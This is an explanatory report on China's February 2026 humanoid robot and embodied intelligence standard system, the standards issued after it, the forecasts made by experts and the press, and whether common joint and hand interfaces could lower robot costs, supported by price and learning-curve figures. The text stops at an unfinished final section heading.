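# Industrial and competitive effects of China's February 2026 humanoid robot standards

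## What did China release in February 2026, and what has followed?

The Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 Edition) is China's first national plan for the technical standards of its humanoid robot industry. A committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees Chinese manufacturing, electronics and telecoms, released it in Beijing on 28 February 2026. Embodied intelligence, or embodied AI, is AI that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid robot.

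The industry was already crowded. *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (Guo, 2026) reports ministry figures from January showing more than 140 Chinese manufacturers and over 330 models. *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026), a newspaper report, puts shipments for 2025 at about 17,000 robots, or roughly fifty per model. The average probably hides a few big sellers and many near-prototypes, but it helps explain why people in the industry wanted common rules, since hardly any manufacturer was making enough of one model to make it cheaply.

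Within weeks, commentators said the plan would lower costs and make mass sales possible. How far it could do so depends on what kind of document it is and when it led to rules that firms could follow.

### A robot, a standard and a standard system

MIIT defines a humanoid robot as an AI-driven "intelligent terminal" with human-like form and abilities that can perform complex tasks on its own, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The hardware includes a torso, arms, legs and hands, along with cameras, touch or force sensors, a battery and onboard computers. An electric motor drives each main joint through gears, and makers increasingly combine the motor, gears, sensors and control electronics in one unit, called an integrated joint. The most intricate part is the dexterous hand, which has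 several independently moving fingers. Chinese engineers often split the software into a "brain", which interprets the scene and plans, and a "cerebellum", which turns the plan into balanced movement.

A technical standard sets a definition, dimension, test or level of performance so that firms that have never dealt with each other can build and measure in the same way. To meet China's new national standard on motion control for humanoids, for example, a robot must update its reading of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and compute whole-body movements in cycles of no more than 20 milliseconds. E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting, explained in 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) that a humanoid that updates less often can barely move, or moves too awkwardly to work. Interface standards instead specify how parts connect mechanically,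 electrically or in data, so that one supplier's joint can replace another's.

A standard system is a plan of the standards an industry ought to have, arranged so that they fit together. It does not itself set requirements that an engineer could build a robot to or a laboratory could test one against. Chinese ministries routinely produce such plans. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated one for the AI industry, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department has circulated one for smart manufacturing, with a target of writing or revising 100 standards by 2026.

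### The February document

MIIT set up the committee behind the plan in December 2025, and the February gathering was its first annual meeting, according to Gasgoo's *China's First Full Industry Chain Standard System for Humanoid Robots Officially Released*. The committee's formal label is MIIT/TC8, but it is also called TC08 or HEIS, the initials of its field in English. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped write the document, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). Some of the companies that the standards will affect also help run the committee. For example, Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, is one of its vice-chairs.

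The plan has six parts, which 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes more fully than most accounts:

- Foundational and common standards, which give general guidance for everything else.
- Brain-inspired intelligence and computing: the robot's "brain" and "cerebellum", the handling of data from start to finish, and the training and deployment of models.
- Limbs and components: torso, arms, legs and dexterous hands, along with the modules for actuation, perception and communication. The stated purpose here is modular development.
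- Complete machines and systems, where hardware and software have to work together.
- Applications, meaning how to develop, run and maintain robots in particular settings.
- Safety and ethics, which cut across the whole life of the product.

The public has seen little more than this outline. Press accounts describe each part in about a sentence, without performance figures or connector dimensions, though a plan of this type would hardly need them. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports in *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that the committee also published an initial list of 52 standards and launched two initiatives, one on identity codes for robots and one on safe development.

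SESEC's article lists fourteen related projects, chosen from the viewpoint of China's national subcommittee for AI standards. Only one belonged to MIIT's new committee. So several bodies are writing standards for these robots in parallel, and not everything that has appeared since February comes from the February plan.

### Which standards bind anyone?

The version of China's Standardization Law that took effect in 2018 ranks mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB, above all others. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails to meet them. Recommended national standards (GB/T) are voluntary, as are the industry standards that ministries issue for their own sectors, such as SJ/T for electronics and YD/T for telecoms. Associations and alliances issue group standards, which apply to members who agree to them or to anyone who chooses to adopt them. *人形机器人最缺一把“尺子” 全国首个团体标准在杭出台*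 (朱, 市闻 and 施, 2026) reports that a group in Hangzhou produced one in 2026 for rating the maturity of a humanoid maker's quality management.

A voluntary, or "recommended", standard becomes binding once a law, a contract or a tender requires it. A state-owned buyer can therefore make compliance with a GB/T or SJ/T standard a condition of sale without any change in the law. A firm that publicly declares that its product follows a standard must also comply with it.

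As of August 2026, the committee had not issued a mandatory standard for humanoids. Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in its secretariat, told 杨 (2026) that it had begun preliminary research on several mandatory national safety standards. Yin also mentioned safety "red lines" and a market-access mechanism with safety built in. If the mandatory standards take effect, robots that fail them could not legally be sold in China.

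Until then, strong wording in the press deserves some care. In the same passage, 北京日报 describes a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second for robots close to people as both a safety red line in the national standards and a suggested maximum. The second description fits a recommended standard better.

The same problem arises with a specification for managing humanoids over their whole life, which came out by the start of June. According to 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, it gives every robot a permanent 29-character identity code, and every humanoid sold or used in China must be on file in an information system. But SESEC's table lists the specification as a sector standard, and 郭 describes it as reference guidance for makers, sellers, users and regulators. Neither June report gives it a standard number. It has still spread quickly. By early June the committee's platform had assigned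 codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, and Unitree had connected all its machines. The ministry can achieve wide adoption without compulsion because it runs the register and its goodwill matters to every firm in the sector.

### From the plan to usable standards

MIIT approved YD/T 6770—2026, which on 1 June became the first embodied AI standard to take effect after February. It sets out how to arrange the environment, build the set of tasks and calculate the scores for benchmark tests of embodied AI, in simulation and in the real world. The lifecycle specification appeared at about the same time.

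In July, MIIT asked for comments on more proposed industry standards, according to *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026). These cover humanoids in electrical substations and home appliance factories, as well as interconnection, battery swapping and after-sales service. In mid-July, the committee held its plenary session in Shaoxing during a "Standards Week" and set up a working group on data. Vice-minister Ke Jixin told the meeting that standards must be put into practice, according to *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026).

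From 25 August to 23 September, MIIT took public comments on a draft guide to building the national standard system for the humanoid industry. The draft keeps the six headings from February, so it looks like the ministry's formal version of the committee's plan. According to *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026), it adds targets for 2028 of at least 100 key standards and more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. There was no sign of a final version by early December, but the committees can and do issue individual standards while the guide remains a draft, which makes the lack of a final version less important.

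In October the market regulator announced the first six national standards for humanoid robots. Five set technical requirements, covering general rules, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and task operation. The sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. All six take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), which cites the regulator. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the perception standard as recommended, and 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) describes the motion control and task operation standards the same way. A wider batch of national standards that month also included humanoid ones, which 李's *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布* (2026) lists separately from the mandatory standards.

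These six began before the February plan. The authorities approved development of the technical requirements in spring 2025 (The Beijing News, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025), some eight months before MIIT's committee existed. Another body, the national committee for robotics standards, coordinated the work. The six would very likely have appeared even if nobody had released anything in February.

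The committee's own main output came on 16 November, when MIIT issued five industry standards in its Announcement No. 30 of 2026. 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) gives their numbers and subjects:

- SJ/T 12353—2026, on building training grounds for humanoid robots
- SJ/T 12354—2026, on managing training data
- SJ/T 12355—2026, on grading robots' intelligence from L0 to L5
- SJ/T 12356—2026, on integrated electric joints
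- SJ/T 12357—2026, on dexterous hands

All five are voluntary, as the "/T" indicates, and took effect on the day of issue. Only the last two deal with hardware interfaces, and most of the argument about cheaper robots depends on them.

Two weeks later, on 30 November, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Among other things, they call for markers that make a robot easy to identify as a robot, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The guidelines are not a technical standard, and they come from a different ministry.

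### How fast is that?

Observers say the committee aims to write standards in six-month cycles, but its secretariat has been vaguer in public. When 杨 asked how standards could keep up with the technology, Yin replied that traditional industries upgrade by the year and humanoid robotics by the month. Yin promised quicker drafting and shorter revisions but did not say how many months they would take. Six months is therefore better treated as a yardstick than as a commitment.

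By that measure, the lifecycle specification did well. SESEC's table, made after the February meeting, still listed it as in preliminary research, but it was released by 1 June, about three months after the meeting. However, it consists mostly of management rules, such as those for registering a robot, which need less testing than technical rules such as those for the load on a knee joint.

The five November standards are harder to judge against the six-month target, because the date work on them began is not public. They came eight and a half months after the February plan and about eleven months after the committee was founded. If drafting began at either point, the committee missed the target by more than two months. If it began in late May, after some preliminary study, the committee met it. Drafts may also have existed before December 2025, in which case the work took longer than eleven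 months. Even eleven months would be fast compared with the national route, where about eighteen months passed between project approval and publication, with almost half a year still to go before the standards take effect.

### What the dates rule out

The February document contained no requirements, so compliance with it cannot have affected prices. The joint and hand standards took effect on 16 November and had been in force for less than three weeks by early December. The six national standards are not yet in force. Any fall in prices or rise in output between March and mid-November 2026 therefore came from something other than compliance with these standards. MIIT's count of humanoid models in China rose from about 330 in January to more than 400 by July, when no common joint interface was in force.

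This argument also applies, though less fully, to the standards already in force in June. A benchmark method could have changed how firms tested their robots over the summer, and an identity code how they kept records, but it is hard to see how either would have made motors cheaper.

Firms can respond to a standard before it is published because they often see it coming, and in this case many of them were writing it. Gasgoo reports that Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi's robotics arm worked on the national perception standard. Yin described a deliberate policy of building early standards work into prototype development, so that a product would already conform when it reached mass production. A company helping to write the standard might well have redesigned a part in the spring to match a draft that outsiders could not read until November.

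But firms can also influence the standards. The values in the national motion-control standard came from repeated talks with leading firms, start-ups and users, and E Lei calls them a floor, not a ceiling. A robot that meets these minimums on the first day may have met them a year earlier, in which case the standard reflects the maker's existing practice. Evidence that firms acted in anticipation of a standard would have to be more specific than a general fall in prices. For example, a firm in the drafting group for SJ/T 12356 might have changed its joint connector before November and given the draft as its reason. A price cut in June by a company with no seat in any working group would be weak evidence.

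## What did experts and the press expect in March 2026?

Most of the optimism about the February plan traces back to one article, Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics*, published on 3 March 2026. Industry experts in the article expected faster "technological iteration" (a shorter cycle of building, testing and improving robots), lower production costs and a path to mass commercialization. Other outlets repeated these points through the rest of the month, often with the same quotations.

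### The committee's reasoning

Liang Liang, the committee's secretary-general, argued that the standards would cut costs. He expected uniform rules for the interfaces, performance and testing of core components to remove barriers between different makers' products. Suppliers could then sell general-purpose modules, firms would spend less on adapting parts to each other, and research money could go to harder problems instead of "low-level redundant work". For example, if ten makers each wanted a knee joint with its own bolt pattern and data protocol, a supplier would have to design, test and stock ten products. If the makers agreed on one design, the supplier could build a single product in ten times the quantity. Liang did not say how much money this would save, or by when.

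Liang argued that firms using robots had no rules to follow, and that standards for particular settings would help products move from pilots to ordinary commercial use by specifying what a robot must do there and how safely. Liang also told the newspaper Global Times that safety rules covering a robot's whole life would settle customers' worries about compliance, and that a fast track for urgent standards would let the rules keep up with the industry. Liang and Jiang Lei, a vice-chair of the committee, put safety first when they spoke to the state broadcaster CCTV. They expected safety standards to speed up adoption by raising public trust, according to excerpts in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026).

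After showing the annual meeting a video of robots assembling parts in a factory, Wang Xingxing of Unitree said that common standards were essential if humanoids were to do real work, especially jobs with many steps. Wang did not explain why, but one possible reason is that failures add up over a long job. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time, so a maker that reports success per step looks far better than one that reports finished jobs. Buyers can't compare the two until someone defines the task and how to score it. This fits Guo's report that Wang's priorities were shared task definitions, evaluation systems and safety standards. Those priorities do not include component interfaces, on which Liang's cost argument rests.

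Jiang said the industry had gone "from zero to one" and now had to go "from one to 10", meaning from one working machine to many. Jiang thought it was still in its infancy, with high costs, fragmented possible uses, AI models that coped badly with unfamiliar situations, and some core components that came from abroad. Jiang considered the shortage of training data critical and thought "interconnectivity" was the key to solving it. Standards could plausibly help with data, since firms that label it the same way can share it. It is much less clear how standards would replace imported parts that no Chinese supplier can yet make well enough.

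The six-month target for writing standards also came from Jiang, who insisted that the results "must be usable standards".

Despite the talk of mass commercialization, Liang and Jiang asked the public on television not to expect too much in the short term. They warned that humanoids would have difficulty working in ordinary homes until data, computing power, AI models and parts such as dexterous hands improved.

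### How independent were these experts?

They were not very independent. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows where the speakers sat:

| Speaker | Organisation | Role on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Liang (listed as "Liang Jing") | Chinese Institute of Electronics | Vice-chair and secretary-general |
| Jiang Lei | Humanoid Robots (Shanghai) | Vice-chair |
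| Wang Xingxing | Unitree | Vice-chair |
| Peng Zhihui | AgiBot | Vice-chair |
| Xiong Youjun | Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics | Vice-chair |
| Chen Jianyu | Robotera | Member |
| Gao Jiyang | Galaxea | Member |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Member |
| Xu Jincheng | PaXini, a maker of touch sensors | Member |
| Zhao Tongyang | EngineAI | None, but a colleague is a member |

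Xie Shaofeng, MIIT's chief engineer, chairs the technical committee. More than half of its 76 members come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Everyone Xinhua, Guo and Global Times quoted by name on the standards or the state of the industry worked for an organisation with a seat on the committee. UBTECH also has a seat. It welcomed the release of the standards as a sign of systematic state guidance, according to Humanoid Guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System*.

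These committee members know the supply chain better than most outsiders, and they may be right. But Liang was promoting the committee's own standards, and a robot maker gains if the common specification is close to what it already builds, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Their doubts are more informative because they had less reason to voice them. Xinhua quoted Zhao Tongyang's remark that car makers can choose among dozens or hundreds of mature suppliers for every part, while humanoid makers have few, which seems to support common parts. In a fuller version of his remarks in Global Times, Zhao said the industry was still far from mass production, partly because a humanoid stays competitive for one or two years at most, too short a time for its maker or suppliers to reach large volumes. A common interface might ease that problem if the same joint could be used in the next model, but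 the technology would still change just as quickly.

Xiong Youjun thought 2026 might be the first year of mass production, but that there was still a long way to go from laboratory samples to real commodities. Chen Jianyu described a batch in which several robots walked badly. Engineers eventually found that workers had applied glue poorly when assembling the motors. Motors that meet the same interface standard can still differ in how well they are glued. Better factory control would have helped, and a standard for testing finished motors might have too.

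### What did outsiders think?

Marina Zhang, who studies China at the University of Technology Sydney, largely agreed with the committee. In The Diplomat on 13 March, Zhang (2026) argued that common interfaces and tests would reduce coordination costs and help robots spread faster. Zhang called standards an "industrial accelerator" in a field where safety and liability are major concerns.

But Zhang saw standards as only one of four strengths in China's approach, along with data from real workplaces, a dense network of component makers, and public money and policy that speed up learning. Zhang noted that motors, power electronics and quality control from the electric vehicle industry were already making robots cheaper. Chinese firms were also selling harmonic reducers, the compact gears used in many robot joints, for 30–50% less than their Japanese rivals. All of this was happening before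 the committee had issued any standards. If joints keep getting cheaper, the other factors Zhang described could also explain it.

MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a Berlin think tank that specialises in China, is more sceptical about the industry and says little about the standards. It describes firms losing money in a price war before their products are fully ready for the market. Its only prediction about the new committee is that it "may precipitate a cull". The committee, by contrast, says the whole industry will benefit. Both predictions could come true if common rules help the surviving firms and drive the rest out of business.

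MERICS reported that the average Chinese industrial humanoid cost CNY 300,000–500,000. It cited the brokerage Guotai Securities, which put the threshold for commercial viability at CNY 160,000, or two years of a worker's pay at CNY 80,000 a year. Prices would have to fall by roughly half to two-thirds to reach it. That threshold may be too high, because UBTECH's founder said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. A robot that worked the same hours at half the efficiency would have to cost about CNY 80,000 to pay for itself in two years.

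### The view from abroad

Some foreign coverage treated the plan as part of a competition between countries. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, described a three-step strategy in which China would set its domestic standard, scale up production around it, and then export it as the de facto international norm. In this view, writing the rules before the market has settled is an advantage. The newspaper did not attribute the strategy to any official or document, so it is best read as an interpretation.

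El Cronista also compared Unitree's G1, already on sale from $13,500, with Tesla's Optimus, a future product estimated to cost more than $20,000. Unitree reached its price without any national standard for humanoids, so the price difference doesn't show what standards can do. The article also mentions research subsidies and priority access to test sites in Beijing's Yizhuang district, either of which could help a robot maker with or without common standards.

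Zhang thought the industry was moving towards two blocs, led by China and the United States, with some firms designing separate versions of their products for each. That would limit how widely Chinese rules could be adopted. Xu Jincheng of PaXini told Guo that further technical progress might give China a significant role in shaping international standards.

The trade press mostly repeated the committee's case. On 22 March, Robotics and Automation News illustrated Liang's point about modular parts with an actuator from one supplier fitting "seamlessly" into another firm's robot, as with standardized car parts. It quoted no outside critic. The example is a fair guess at the aim, but nobody had yet published an interface that an actuator could be built to fit.

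### What the coverage got wrong

Several accounts give the wrong date for the unveiling, though the errors do little harm. A photo caption in *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) gives 27 February, a day early. Zhang gives 3 March, perhaps from the date of Xinhua's article, and El Cronista wrote in March that the system had come out "this month".

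Some writers mistook a plan for finished rules. On the day of the release, TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) correctly called it a framework. Digital Watch's *Safety and ethics standards for robotics established in China* announced the country's "first national standards" for humanoids. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Lan's commentary *New rules for robots* (2026) used the present tense, as though the system had already unified the industry's terminology and standardized how firms manage data.

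The worst misreport came on 31 March, when Robotics and Automation News (2026) described the plan as mandating emergency stops and limits on force, and as setting a safety baseline "that all manufacturers must meet". No such obligation existed. Mandatory standards were still being planned even in December. El Día's *China prepara límites al “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides* (2026) reports a plan for nine, including one on ethical design, with 18 months allowed for drafting. Anyone who believed the March report would have expected effects on safety and sales almost immediately, and might have attributed any later changes to the standards.

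### The predictions as claims that can be checked

Nobody who made a prediction in March said what would prove it wrong. The table restates these predictions, along with MERICS's, so that evidence could support or undermine them.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Common interfaces lower production costs | Makers change joint or hand suppliers without redesigning the robot, and pay less | Makers keep ordering custom parts, or parts outside the standards get cheaper just as fast |
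| Standards speed up development | Teams reuse each other's data or test results and improve their robots sooner | Teams still collect and label everything themselves, or hold back better designs to stay within a standard |
| Standards open the way to mass sales | Buyers cite standards in tenders and reorder robots that do useful work | Sales grow as fast where nobody cites a standard, or most robots go to laboratories, training centres and shows |
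| Safety standards win trust | Customers or insurers let compliant robots work closer to people | Customers insist on the same precautions whether or not a robot complies |
| The committee's work thins out the industry | Makers leave after failing a test or losing a tender that cites a standard | Makers leave because their money runs out, or their number keeps rising |
| Chinese rules become international norms | Foreign regulators, buyers or international committees adopt them | Chinese exporters redesign or retest robots to meet other countries' rules |

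The first row needs more evidence than a lower retail price, because firms in a price war can sell below cost. The prices robot makers pay for comparable parts are better evidence.

Sales figures also need care because the counts for 2025 disagree. MERICS reports that 12,800 humanoids were made in China. Lan cites the research firm Omdia for about 13,000 shipped worldwide, more than 70% of them by AgiBot and Unitree together. The Chinese newspaper figure is 17,000 shipments. If China shipped 26,000 robots in 2026, that would be about twice the MERICS figure but only 53% more than the newspaper figure.

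Output was also growing very fast before any of the standards took effect. AgiBot announced its 10,000th humanoid on 30 March, three months after its 5,000th, according to Robotics and Automation News. A steep rise in output over 2026 was therefore likely even without the February plan.

Government buying also makes the standards' effect harder to isolate. In June, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned assets launched a programme to train robots for real workplaces. Xinhua reports that the goals are regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units, though that capacity may not lead to equivalent sales. If a state-owned firm orders robots under the programme and cites a standard in the tender, the programme may still have done more than the standard to prompt the order.

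## Can common interfaces make humanoid robots cheaper to build?

Common interfaces can probably reduce costs for makers that buy their joints and hands from suppliers, but the saving is likely to be modest unless the industry also settles on common designs for the parts themselves. Chinese humanoids had already become much cheaper before any maker could comply with a common standard for joints or hands.

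### What do the parts cost?

A wheeled humanoid that can do useful work costs about 150,000 yuan, according to a breakdown given in June 2026 by He Jingjie, marketing director at Weimaier, a Chinese supplier of wheeled robot bases. The figure comes from 钛媒体's *2026年，人形机器人关键零部件成本降了多少？*, which draws on interviews with people at two suppliers and one robot maker.

| Part | Cost (yuan) | Share of total | He's target for a robot under 100,000 yuan |
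|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 60,000 | 40% | 30,000 |
| Wheeled base | 50,000 | 33% | 30,000 |
| Dexterous hands | 20,000 | 13% | 10,000 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 20,000 | 13% | Not given |

Joints make up more of the cost of a walking humanoid than of a wheeled one, because it has leg joints instead of a wheeled base. 钛媒体 puts integrated joints at over half of a humanoid's parts cost, without giving a source. The figure is plausible, since each arm alone usually has six or seven joints.

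### How could a shared interface save money?

The simplest saving is in engineering. 北京日报 reports that E Lei, head of standards at the centre that led the drafting of the national motion-control standard, compared common interfaces to universal screw holes on a car, because a parts maker no longer has to study each customer's machine before designing for it. If, for illustration, designing, tooling and testing a new joint costs 2 million yuan, that adds 2,000 yuan to the cost of each joint when the maker produces 1,000 of them, and 250 yuan when it produces 8,000.

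Production runs for each robot model are very short. At the 2025 average of about fifty robots per model, a two-armed model would need only 600–700 arm joints a year. Quanzhibo, a large supplier that can make roughly 10,000 joints a month, could produce a year's supply for such a model in about two days, so it would much rather make one joint for all robot makers.

Common interfaces also make it easier for a robot maker to change supplier and therefore to bargain. Brokers expect them to help makers compare prices and choose suppliers, according to 中财网's *人形机器人行标落地 评级检测与关节部件率先受益* (2026), although the article wrongly calls the November standards mandatory. The brokers expect testing firms and makers of consistent parts to benefit first. Some suppliers may have profit to bargain over. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, found that much of the industry was still losing money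 in September while suppliers, especially of hands, were doing better. A lower price for a hand saves the robot maker money, but at first it may only move profit from the supplier to the robot maker. Production gets cheaper if the pressure on prices then makes suppliers find better ways to build hands.

Common tests could also cut costs, because a supplier need only test a joint once if every customer accepts the same test. 朱 and colleagues report that a group of testing and research bodies in Hangzhou has compiled 76 non-standard test methods for humanoids moving from the laboratory to production. The group works with the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland to build foreign requirements into product development, which it hopes will make compliance cheaper for exporters. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AgiBot, told 郭 that the benchmark standard that took effect in June would reduce development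 costs.

But the robot maker still has to check the finished machine. Leju Robotics puts each robot through 77 inspections and 41 simulated work scenarios before shipping it, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). A joint certificate might remove a few of those checks.

### What do the November standards fix?

SJ/T 12356 covers integrated electric joints, particularly those in the torso and legs. It sets common interfaces, performance measures and test methods so that companies and laboratories can compare joints on the same basis, according to 中金在线. SJ/T 12357 covers the design, testing, evaluation and delivery of dexterous hands. It aims partly to end the mismatched interfaces that slow down fitting a hand to a robot.

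A robot joint has mechanical, electrical and software interfaces. Its bolt holes and output shaft must fit the robot's frame, its plug and voltage must match the power supply, and it must use messages that let the robot's computer command movements and read back position or temperature. Replacing a joint with one that has the same bolt holes but uses different messages requires new software. The published summary of the joint standard doesn't specify a bolt pattern, voltage or message format. A standard that prescribed all of these would save far more money than one that only required each supplier to document its own.

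The standards for common interfaces are still incomplete. According to Xinhua, a separate standard on interconnection systems for humanoids was only a proposal in June. In August, the draft guide to the standard system still described common interfaces as an urgent need.

The performance measures and tests may matter as much as the connectors, because a joint that is cheap to buy becomes expensive if it soon fails. A group in Shanghai surveyed the market in October 2024, found no standards for integrated joints, and began drafting one on how to measure their average time between failures, according to its drafting notes (2025). The drafters included Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), which employs the committee's vice-chair, Jiang Lei. For hands, Tianjin's robot industry association had already issued a grading standard in June 2025, seventeen months before SJ/T 12357.

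China has also revised two national standards for harmonic reducer gears, which are used inside robot joints. The revisions take effect in April 2027 and are the first major updates in more than thirty years, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). Chinese suppliers were already undercutting their Japanese rivals under the old standards, so updated standards were evidently not needed to make the gears cheaply.

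### How much could longer production runs save?

Manufacturers often find that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The usual formula is:

cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, is 1 − 2^(−*b*), where *b* is the exponent of the learning curve. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) cites 15% as a general rule for manufacturing, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.234. It adds that too few large industrial humanoids are being made for the rule to apply yet.

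Suppose eight robot makers have each made the same number of joints, each to its own design. If they had all used one design, its cumulative output would be eight times as large, which is three doublings. At a 15% learning rate, the joint would cost 0.85³, or 61%, as much, a fall of about 39%. If joints are half of parts cost, total parts cost would fall by about 19%, or some 29,000 yuan on a robot with 150,000 yuan of parts. Knees and wrists need joints of different sizes, but the same arithmetic works for each size.

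This is close to a best case, because a common connector does not make the motors, gears and electronics behind it the same. The saving shrinks quickly if they stay different:

| What becomes common (illustrative) | Fall in joint cost | Fall in total parts cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole joint: eight designs become one | 39% | 19% |
| Parts worth half the joint's cost | 19% | 10% |
| The whole joint, but eight designs become only four | 15% | 8% |
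| Connectors and fittings worth a tenth of the joint's cost | 4% | 2% |

The savings would also be uneven. A maker that already produced half of all joints would gain only one doubling and save 15% on its joints, while one with a sixteenth of the output would gain four doublings and save 48%. A market leader therefore has less reason than its small rivals to want common parts. This might be one reason Wang Xingxing of Unitree asked in March for shared tasks, tests and safety standards, but not shared joints.

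The example compares two industries that have each made the same number of joints, so it can't be used to predict how much prices will drop as soon as everyone adopts a standard. Manufacturers would have little experience producing a new common joint, so at first it could cost more than the designs it replaced. Adding the saving on engineering would usually count it twice, because learning curves fitted to total unit cost usually include the effect of spreading fixed costs over more units.

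### Have standard designs cut costs elsewhere?

Nuclear power offers one of the more direct tests. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, estimated cost and construction time together for French and American reactors. Reactors took less time to build, and so cost less, when those under construction at the same time were less varied in design. Experience with a reactor model also lowered the cost of later reactors of that model, but only if the same engineering firm was in charge. By the same logic, a common robot joint might save much less if it were built in eight factories than in one.

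Evidence from memory chips supports the same conclusion. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly data from individual firms on seven generations of chips made between 1974 and 1992. It found an average learning rate of 20%, and that firms learned three times as much from making a chip themselves as from a rival making one. Rivals therefore learn from each other even without merging their designs, which makes merging less valuable. If makers of robot joints already learned a third as much from a rival's production as from their own, moving from eight designs to one would cut the cost of joints in the worked example by about 19% instead of 39%.

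They also found that little of the learning carried over from one chip generation to the next. That is a concern for humanoid makers, because Zhao Tongyang estimates that a humanoid stays competitive for only a year or two. A stable interface would help if suppliers kept making the same joint for the next robot. If they redesigned the joint each time, they would lose much of the saving, even if it still fitted the interface.

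Lower costs do not always reach the buyer, either. In 1886, railways in the American South converted 13,000 miles of track to the standard gauge over two days, so that trains could run through to the rest of the country. Gross (2020), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, compared freight records by route and found that traffic moved from steamships to the railways, which were running a cartel, but that freight prices and total shipments did not change. Chinese humanoid makers, by contrast, are in a price war, so any saving on joints would be much more likely to reach their customers.

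The cases of reactors, chips and railways are only loosely comparable to a voluntary standard for robot joints, but they give reason to expect less than the 39% in the example.

### How far have prices fallen?

Most prices below come from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), which drew partly on company filings. The G1's price cut comes from 差评's *宇树要上市了，它是怎么赚到钱的* (2026). Unitree's average price for 2025 is calculated from the revenue and sales in its prospectus, as reported by 陈 (2026) in *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*.

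| Robot | Price (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Unitree humanoids, average | 593,000 in 2023; 260,000 in 2024; 166,000 in 2025 |
| Leju Kuavo, average | About 416,000 in 2024 (implied); 308,100 in 2025 |
| Unitree G1, basic version | 99,000, cut to 85,000 in 2026 |
| Astribot T1, industrial | From 89,900 in June 2026 |
| Booster K1 | From 29,900 in June 2026 |
| Unitree R1, dual-arm version | From 26,900 in June 2026 |
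| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 in June 2026 |

Unitree's average price fell by 72% in two years, more than the price of any one robot, because the company added a cheaper model. In 2023 its only humanoid was the H1, which cost several hundred thousand yuan. By 2025 it was also selling the smaller G1 for 99,000 yuan. The price of the basic G1 has fallen by 14%.

The cheapest robots are also simpler. Dong Ye, Quanzhibo's board secretary, told 钛媒体 that makers reach 10,000 yuan mainly by leaving out high-precision sensors and reducing the number of ways the robot can move. He Jingjie did not think there had been a large, general fall in humanoid prices.

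Prices for industrial humanoids are even harder to compare, because the quoted figures can't all refer to the same kind of machine. Dong said prices had fallen from around a million yuan to 500,000–700,000 in a year, yet Astribot was advertising one for 89,900. In August, Zhao Tongyang of EngineAI said that a general-purpose robot for practical work now cost less than 100,000 yuan, down from more than a million three years earlier, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026).

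Unitree's accounts are more useful than price lists for estimating production cost. The estimates below apply the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) to the average price of its humanoids. They are approximate because that margin also covers its robot dogs, and humanoids brought in only about half of its main revenue in 2025.

| Year | Humanoids shipped | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Estimated cost per humanoid (yuan) |
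|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 593,000 | 44% | 331,000 |
| 2024 | 537 | 260,000 | 56% | 113,000 |
| 2025 | 5,511 | 166,000 | 60% | 66,000 |

On these figures, cost fell by about 80%, faster than price, so Unitree was not simply selling at a loss to win customers. Cost fell about 16% for each doubling of cumulative shipments, close to the 15% rule. But part of the drop comes from the switch to a smaller robot, so the true learning rate was probably lower.

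### What made them cheaper?

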